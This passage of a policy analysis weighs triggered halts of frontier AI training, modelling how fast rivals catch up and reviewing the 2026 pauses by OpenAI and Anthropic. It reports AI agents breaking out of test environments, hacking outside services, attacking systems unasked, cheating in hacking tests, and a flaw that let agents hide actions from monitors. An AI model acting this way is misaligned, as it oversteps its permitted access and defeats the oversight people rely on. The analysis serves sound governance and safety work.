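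(0.72 × 0.2) / (0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28) ≈ 0.34.

If nobody had known that A had crossed the threshold, the same clean result would have left only a 14 per cent chance that B had crossed it. A's crossing is a reason to examine B more thoroughly than usual, because a clean result on an ordinary test is no longer very reassuring.

The result depends mainly on how much scale matters, so the next table varies that and keeps the initial chance for B at 45 per cent.

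| How much scale matters | Chance of crossing if scale is enough / not enough | B after A crosses | B after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.8 / 0.1 | 72% | 34% |
| Somewhat | 0.6 / 0.3 | 50% | 17% |
| Hardly at all | 0.5 / 0.4 | 46% | 14% |

Broad capabilities probably belong in the top row and most propensities nearer the bottom. In the bottom row, A's crossing makes B less than one percentage point more likely to cross too. B might still be dangerous, but any case for stopping it was almost as strong before anyone tested A.

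Regulators also have to count the models that did not cross. Suppose four other models of this size had already passed the same 80 per cent test when A failed it. With the numbers in the top row, the chance that a further, untested model has crossed would be only about 21 per cent, because four clean results are strong evidence that scale alone is not enough to make a model cross. If instead a second model had failed, with no clean results, the chance for a third would rise from 72 to about 79 per cent. Regulators who react to the first crossing without checking how many similar models have been tested could badly overestimate the danger from B.

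### What each halt has to assume

On the top row's numbers, a lineage halt leaves B running even though its model has probably crossed. The halt is reasonable only if A's crossing immediately leads to tests of B and every other model of similar ability. One clean test would still leave a 34 per cent chance that B's model has crossed, and a second, independent one would lower it to about 9 per cent at best. Because skills can appear abruptly, testers would also need to retest B as its training continued.

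A comparable-scale halt stops B without this wait. Whether that is justified depends on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on the probability that B is dangerous. At 72 per cent, stopping B makes sense even if letting a dangerous run continue would be only 40 per cent as bad as stopping a harmless one. At 34 per cent, the probability after a clean test, letting a dangerous run continue would have to be about twice as bad to justify stopping B. That is surely true of a model that might escape human control, so B should stay stopped in that case. If the danger is skill at cyberattack, the clean test might be enough to let B resume.

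Compute is a rather poor way to choose which finished models to stop. Regulators could instead use a general capability score and stop every developer with a model within, say, 0.2 units of A's on Ho and colleagues' scale. That would have distinguished GPT-5 from GPT-4.5, and it would include a small distilled model that a compute line would miss. Regulators would still need a compute line for new runs, because a run that has not started has no score. Developers would also have a reason to do badly on the benchmarks, so outside testers would have to run them.

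Justifying a worldwide halt also requires an assumption about C. Suppose C's run, a fifth the size of A's, has a 30 per cent chance of crossing if A's scale is enough for most recipes to cross, and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. A's crossing would then raise the chance that C has crossed from about 18 to 27 per cent. That is too low to treat C's present model as probably dangerous, though it might justify stopping C if the possible harm was extreme. Otherwise, the case for a worldwide halt has to rely on what C is likely to build next.

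### Triggers that justify stopping others

The case for stopping models outside A's lineage is strongest when the trigger measures general ability, such as carrying out long projects without help or doing AI research. These tasks draw on many skills, and a model's general score predicts its performance on them fairly well. If A crosses such a trigger, regulators should presume that rivals with similar scores have crossed it or soon will, and stop them until thorough tests show otherwise.

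The evidence is less clear for cyberattack skill. The AISI results suggest that rivals' models can cross a threshold within weeks of the first, but they also show that the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set and which checkpoint is tested. Regulators could order tests of every comparable model within days of the first crossing, and stop any developer whose model also crossed the threshold or who refused testing. This would interrupt B's training only briefly if its model proved much weaker than A's.

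If A crossed the threshold because of specialised data or an unusual method, the order should cover A and anyone else using that data or method, whatever the size of their runs. Officials may not know the cause on the first day. If the capability is dangerous enough, they could stop comparable runs while they investigate, then lift the order on B once they find a cause that does not apply to it.

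When the danger is a propensity, the halt should normally cover only A's lineage. An unrequested attack by A's model is a good reason to stop A and test B's model in the same simulation, but it is weak evidence that B's model would do the same. If B's model also attacks unasked, the two companies may have made the same mistake in training. Regulators should then stop everyone who trains that way, including developers far too small for a compute threshold to cover.

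## How soon rivals catch up with a halted leader

C's likely next model depends on how fast C catches up with A after A stops. In the example so far, B is three months behind A and catches up in three months, while C is six months behind and catches up in six. This assumes that the raw lead (how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now) equals the catch-up time (how many months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped). Researchers can estimate raw leads by comparing released models, but catch-up time is harder to estimate because it also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has done.

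### How far behind followers are today

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers control. Many of the best open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so the comparison is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier Epoch AI comparison, the gap was three months and about 7 points.

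The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyberattack skill in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The tests covered specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

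Amodei has said that only a few months separate American frontier companies, but his remark does not cover rivals in other countries. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes it from a passage explaining why a six-week delay was substantial for Anthropic. Amodei is well informed, but this is his judgement rather than a measurement, and he had a reason to stress how close his rivals were.

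These figures may understate a leader's advantage. Comparisons based on release dates miss models that a developer has finished but not released. Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months.

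A follower that is four months behind may also need more than four months to reach the leader's present level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. The 3.4 months is the time since a closed model first scored 51, and GLM's developer might need much longer to get from 51 to 60.

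The gap can be even larger on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. The test that triggers a halt would probably measure skills this difficult, so a rival that looks four months behind on a general index could be further than that from crossing the threshold.

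The example's gaps of three months for B and six months for C are therefore realistic, though six months may be too short for the most demanding skills.

### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower chasing a leader that has stopped. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the sole author of this working paper and a companion working paper on racing laboratories. Neither has been peer reviewed. Both describe scenarios whose inputs Gan assumed, fitted or took from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The algebra holds for any inputs, but most of the figures in months and percentages depend on them.

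In the model, the follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge by publication, staff moves, copying or theft. Let G be the gap in capability, a the amount the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −a − δG.

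The follower's own research takes the same amount off the gap every month. Diffusion takes off less and less, because there is less left to learn. If the gap was G₀ on the day the leader stopped, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u is the follower's gain from diffusion on the day of the halt, divided by its gain from its own research. If u is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from diffusion as from its own research.

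Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace with the leader by moving at a + δG₀ a month, so the raw lead was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

When there is almost no diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, and C would need about six months. When u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months. Diffusion then accounts for about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start and closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The table applies the formula with u at 3.9.

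| Months since the leader stopped | Gap still to close | Follower's speed, compared with before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end, it is progressing at a fifth of its old speed because it has nothing left to learn from the leader.

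The 12-month figure is an input to the model, though. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading country was four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan calculates how much diffusion would make those two estimates consistent. Diffusion must account for 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months, and 58 per cent if it is eight. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same one-year estimate as a limit on how long a regulator can delay the leader.

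Scher and colleagues estimate a shorter time, around six months, for the nearest Chinese company. If that company was also six months behind, the formula would imply that none of its progress came from diffusion, which is hard to believe. If it was four months behind, a little over half of its progress would come from diffusion. Nobody has measured this share directly, and it largely determines whether C needs six months or 12.

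The leader's government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing diffusion. Chip export controls mainly affect the follower's research, and better security at A mainly affects diffusion. When the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, a 10 per cent cut in either one adds about 0.6 months. In a fuller simulation, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raised the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving diffusion raised it to 14.9. Neither adds more than a few months in these simulations, which leave out what the measures would cost and whether they would work.

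### Followers with more compute

In the fuller version of the model, the follower's research speeds up as its models improve and its computing power grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed, so research speed doubles every year.

The follower takes 12 months to catch up in this version only if its own research is very weak. That research adds only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. A follower with more compute can keep the same six-month lag with less diffusion, and it catches up sooner because its own research, unlike diffusion, does not slow as the gap closes.

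For a follower that learns nothing from the leader, the catch-up time is

T = ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ] / γ.

Here L is the lag in months, d is how many months of a mutual pause have passed, κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth of research capacity, about 5.8 per cent. With a six-month lag, equal compute and no earlier pause, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. It needs less than six months because it repeats the leader's research with more compute than the leader had at the time. The 4.4-month figure does not depend on the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, but it depends on how fast compute grows and how much compute speeds up research. If compute stopped growing, the follower would need six months.

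The next table shows how long followers of different strength, all six months behind, would need to catch up with the leader. The later columns assume that both sides paused for one or two years before the follower secretly resumed training.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months of mutual pause | After 24 months |
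|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

Catch-up times fall during a mutual pause because both countries keep installing chips. After two years, each has 16 times as much compute and four times as much research capacity. In the simple formula, making a four times as large lowers u from 3.9 to about 1 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 5.1. The fuller model, in which research also speeds up during the chase, gives 5.74 months. A comparison of the two countries' models would still show the same gap as on the first day of the pause.

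This decline is one of the more robust results. If going from AI that automates coding to AI better than top human experts takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the lead after two years is 5.80 months instead of 5.74. But the decline depends on compute continuing to double every six months, so a halt that also restricted new chips would preserve more of the original 12-month lead.

### B and C after A stops

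B has 80 per cent of A's compute and is three months behind. If the size of a training run is a fair guide to research compute, B would catch up in about 2.8 months, according to the formula for a follower without diffusion. B might need less time because it can also learn from A by hiring its staff and reading its papers. The original assumption of three months was therefore about right for a close domestic rival. If A alone stops for six months, B will catch up after about three months and be ahead for the rest.

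C's run used a fifth of A's compute. The 12-month figure is for a follower with only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. C is closer to the follower with 18 per cent, so it would catch up in between seven and eight months, though it could still take 12 if its methods are much less efficient than A's. In either case, a six-month halt that stopped A and B but not C should end before C caught up, but a year-long halt probably would not.

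A would also have more compute when it resumed. Gan calculates that a laboratory starting a year late could progress at its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, 18 months of planned progress would take about 11.2 months, so the year's pause would delay the end by only about five months. After a three-year pause, the same progress would take less than four months. A long halt without limits on chips would therefore be followed by a sudden burst of progress. This assumes that A keeps buying chips at the usual rate during the halt, which its investors might not allow.

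A could slow down instead of stopping. In the simple model, a leader stays ahead indefinitely as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. To stay ahead of the weakest follower in the table, A would need to use only about 0.86 per cent of its compute for capability research. It would need 10 per cent to stay ahead of C and 40 per cent to stay ahead of B, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. A could therefore slow down a lot and stay ahead of C, but B would pass it unless the slowdown was small. The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 was also partial because, according to UA.News, its smaller-scale research continued.

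### How long two countries could keep a pause

The shrinking catch-up time matters most for a worldwide halt. If C's country secretly resumes training, A's government has to find out and restart before C catches up. If catching up takes 5.74 months instead of 12, inspectors have to work about twice as fast.

Gan models this as a game between two governments. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to a pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. A government does better by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent. The less time there is, the more monitoring it takes to reach that chance. Each government will give up at most 1.5 of its payoff for monitoring, because that is the difference between a mutual pause and a race.

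At the assumed cost of monitoring, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost keeps the pause worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it means the pause never starts. If A's government needs two months to restart its programme, the pause stops being worthwhile earlier, at month 10.9. Between countries with equal compute and capability, a pause might last about a year or be impossible from the start, depending on how large a head start would decide the contest.

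Month 18.9 is not reliable as a forecast, because no evidence supports the payoffs it depends on. Deterrence is also a low standard. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. That is far too often if the danger is a model that escapes human control. Reducing it to 10 per cent would require monitoring about six times as intensive.

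Being overtaken may also matter less than the game assumes. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never responds. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has only its own slow research to rely on. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI better than top experts, in month 39.6. This would reassure a government that cares mainly about winning, but not one that fears the follower might lose control of its AI in the meantime.

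### One laboratory's restraint

Within one country, A's halt may also change how fast B chooses to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

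A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together, and calls the minimum reduction the hurdle. For a racing laboratory it is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month early (a different quantity from the κ above), and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month.

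If a common rule set one research share for all three laboratories, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25 per cent. No laboratory could then gain on the others by hurrying, and the industry would take into account all the danger that haste creates. A racing laboratory takes into account only a third of the danger from its own speed, and it also hopes to take the prize from its rivals.

In the baseline scenario, racing laboratories put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the laboratories limits that share to 0.06 per cent. They then take 69 months to finish, and the risk falls to 6 per cent. If the rule may delay them by no more than a year, the risk is 47 per cent.

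Gan then lets one laboratory restrain itself while the other two do what suits them.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Share its rivals choose | Risk if only one is restrained | Risk if all three are | Part of the common rule's benefit that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One laboratory's restraint therefore removes a little over a quarter of the risk that the same limit would remove if it bound everyone. Most of this reduction comes directly from the restrained laboratory. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would have fallen from 75 to about 61 per cent. Their slowing from 50 to 35 per cent removes only about four more points.

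The rivals slow down because each has a better chance of the prize when A drops back, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the contest between the remaining two is also closer, which makes a month's head start worth more and gives them a reason to speed up. Gan shows that, for a small act of restraint, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a laboratory is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

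With three laboratories, that threshold is 3. The baseline prize is three times a laboratory's other value, so a small slowdown by one doesn't affect the others, although a large one slows them too. With five laboratories, the threshold is 15, and rivals are more likely to speed up when one laboratory slows slightly. If one of three laboratories dropped out, the same formula implies that the other two would speed up only if the prize was worth less than a laboratory's other value. The common fear that rivals will race harder when A stops is therefore less convincing when the prize is very large, though they would already have been racing hard.

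These results depend on more guesswork than the catch-up times do. Gan chose the 50 per cent racing share and then adjusted the importance of arriving early until the model's laboratories chose it, so the model cannot show that real laboratories race that hard. The 75 per cent risk is again the AI Futures Project's judgement. If the risk is 25 per cent instead, the racing hurdle is about seven times the common rule's, rather than 33 times, and the common rule cuts the risk to 3.8 per cent. The figures for one restrained laboratory cover only the 75 per cent case. They also apply only to a fixed research share, whereas A's halt would end when A met its conditions.

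The qualitative result is more believable, because it depends only on laboratories sharing the danger and competing for the prize. It also explains why a voluntary promise by all three would be fragile, since each would gain by speeding up again once all had slowed to the common rule's pace. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change this in the model, because it calls for audits and sets no limit on speed. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent would lower the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would respond by putting 75 per cent of their compute into capability research.

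Diffusion of findings can also weaken the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. But C would read the same publications, so A's government would have to choose between slowing the race with B and keeping its lead over C, unless it could share A's findings with B alone.

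### Stopping followers in turn

evhub's defence of the lineage halt was that it does not matter how soon B catches up, because B will have to stop at the same trigger. If that works, the 27 per cent figure does not apply. The rivals in that calculation are free to continue to the end, as they would be if A paused voluntarily or if B could game the test. A trigger that stops each developer in turn is closer to a common rule, except that it limits capability instead of research compute and leaves everyone free to race up to the limit.

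Given these catch-up times, regulators would have less than three months after A crossed the threshold to prepare for B to cross it, and perhaps much less if B's real lag was shorter than its published models suggested. B would keep advancing at nearly full speed, because most of its progress comes from its own research. Regulators would therefore have to retest it more often as it got closer to the threshold.

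A follower that relies heavily on diffusion is easier to stop in time. In the 12-month case, it is progressing at a fifth of its earlier speed when it reaches A's level, so its model changes less between tests and the trigger can be set closer to the point of real danger. This advantage would shrink if the follower had as much compute as C, or if its own models began to speed up its research.

Stopping each follower in turn will not stop C if C's government does not apply the trigger. C will then reach A's level after seven to 12 months and continue. For a danger such as cyberattack, that delay still helps, because it gives defenders more than twice as long to repair their software as they would have before B arrived. If the danger is loss of control, the delay helps only if A, B and their government use it, for example to make A's model safe enough to resume or to persuade C's government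 to adopt the same trigger before C reaches A's level.

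## What happened when single developers paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026 while other developers carried on, much as developer A would under a lineage halt. The pauses are only a partial test of such a halt because they were short, no government ordered them, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

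OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra came closest to a triggered halt. The company's if-then commitment, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of cyberattack skill. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below.

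After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra unless the work met stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the release delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

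Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In a test led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

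OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. The release began less than four weeks after the first warning, and OpenAI's decisions had not bound anyone else.

OpenAI paused the work on suspicion. If it had waited for confirmation, the work could have continued for another 25 days under the old security rules. By the time it had confirmation, OpenAI had already restarted the large run and was preparing to release the model. Its framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI judged that it had them.

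This is fairly close to evhub's design, in which a capability test starts the halt and a safety test ends it. The stop also covered Astra's successors. The safety test was the weak point because OpenAI ran it on its own product. In a set of attempts to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

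AISI's simulations, published later in September, suggested the opposite. In them, Astra carried out unrequested attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be right. But a regulator deciding whether A could resume would have had to weigh them against each other, and AISI published its results when Astra was already available to customers.

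### Pauses after agents broke out

OpenAI's other training pauses followed incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case.

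OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on 18 August, after the pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The August statement attributes the slower pace to both the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra, while the September statement ties the two-week pause to the incident.

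Some of the slowdown continued after the pause ended. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If the system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents the company had disclosed in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI cybersecurity test. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool to block escape attempts. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work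 since April.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a model exploited a configuration error to get out of the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had built for training. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, and lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI kept some of its systems running during the pause. According to an OpenAI post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), teams of agents running on the company's strongest cyber models searched the research systems for weaknesses. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and a hardware channel that let isolated agents communicate. A total ban on using the model that crossed the danger threshold would have ruled out this kind of testing.

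Outsiders could not confirm all of OpenAI's repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

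| Pause | Cause | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security rules | Capability | From 7 August, lifted piece by piece | Astra work that met the rules |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Some research under new controls |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and capability | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
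| Anthropic: some reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Incidents | Several weeks in summer | Other training |
| OpenAI: frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | Incident | 20 September to 1 October | Security testing with its own models |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

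### Anthropic's delay in November

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it wanted better protection for the next model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time. No incident or failed capability test prompted this pause, the last in the table.

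In the same passage, Amodei adds that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would therefore use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait partly addresses the problem of a halted developer using its dangerous model to plan the next one, but only for two weeks.

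Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month. The author still believes that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

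A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and might use the six weeks, and the chips, for the later stages of their training. In that case the delay could be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is some reassurance, but an employee would have to know the original schedule and be willing to report the deception. A record of what the chips were doing would be more reliable evidence.

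### Rivals during the pauses

Rivals kept releasing models after OpenAI stopped its frontier training on 20 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon.

The dates don't support the conclusion that Anthropic and Google were taking advantage of the pauses. Opus 5.5 must have been almost ready when OpenAI stopped, since no company can train and test a frontier model in two days. Google's series began around 30 September, a day before OpenAI resumed. Google released Neon during Anthropic's delay, but would have started work on it well before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November.

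Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on a general index of model ability and came third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The two companies that had paused, OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore still had the best released models. This is consistent with short pauses doing little to weaken a leader's position, but we cannot tell from the index what the two companies would have released if they had not paused. Anthropic's pretraining delay cannot affect any product until 2027.

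Google's biggest advantage was price. Neon scored 59 on a test of coding agents, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 58, but Neon cost an average of $6.86 a task, compared with $15.47 for Fable and $12.61 for Opus. Kavukcuoglu (2026) also advertised the lower cost in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. If programmers did switch to Google in November, price would explain it at least as well as a pause would.

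As of the end of November 2026, no known figures show customers leaving either company because it had paused. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", but that could mean lost research time as easily as lost customers. Anthropic's share price is no better as a measure. It rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's essay, but funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day regardless of the essay.

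Anthropic's longer delay in releasing Mythos is more informative. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 for some time by then, so the delay did not cause its success, but it shortened the period in which Anthropic could sell a clearly better model. Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. Because Anthropic delayed a release, not a training run, it could have kept improving its models in private.

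Rivals also had little time to respond to the summer pauses. OpenAI announced the Astra pause as it began and said on 18 August that its largest run was still on hold, but it restarted that run ten days later. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's pause became public only afterwards. So we cannot tell from these pauses whether one laboratory would speed up or slow down on learning that another had stopped, which Gan's model of racing laboratories tries to predict. The pauses may also have overlapped, and if OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing down, neither gained much on the other. In that respect the summer was more like an uncoordinated halt of several large developers than a lineage halt.

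### Promises with a way out

The companies paused in a year when their formal promises to stop alone were weakening. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

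OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

These conditions would undermine a voluntary lineage halt when it mattered most. Suppose A stops at the trigger and B catches up about three months later. A no longer has a significant lead, so under a policy like Anthropic's it could resume. If B also releases its model with weaker safeguards, A could lower its own under a clause like OpenAI's. evhub's argument depends on A remaining stopped while B reaches the same point and stops too. A law could require that of both companies, but a voluntary promise with either condition would let A resume as soon as B caught up.

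The companies have reasons for the conditions. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are essential to keep caution from putting a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its executives would find a long pause hard to defend to shareholders if a rival with worse safeguards took its business.

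Both companies still make some promises that do not mention rivals. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future, and thinks every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know this. Without a test, the promise depends on executives reaching a conclusion that would end their own business.

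Both companies were more cautious in 2026 than these conditional promises required. Anthropic delayed in November, nine months after weakening its policy, though no incident forced it to. But neither company has had to stay stopped while a competitor overtook it, which is much harder than stopping for a few weeks.

### From voluntary pauses to a binding order

OpenAI stopped part of its Astra work within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical, so a cooperative company can obey a regulator's order to stop very quickly. OpenAI also let work resume one piece at a time, starting with safety research. A binding order could do the same, so that a developer can study a dangerous model without training a stronger one.

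However, the regulator should be careful about expecting such quick restarts. After an escape, a company can repair its network, have its own agents attack the network again and resume within days, as OpenAI did in September. A model that has crossed a capability trigger still has the capability, so showing that it is safe to go further could take much longer. OpenAI restarted its large run three weeks after the first warning about Astra because it accepted better safeguards as sufficient, but an outside regulator might have wanted more.

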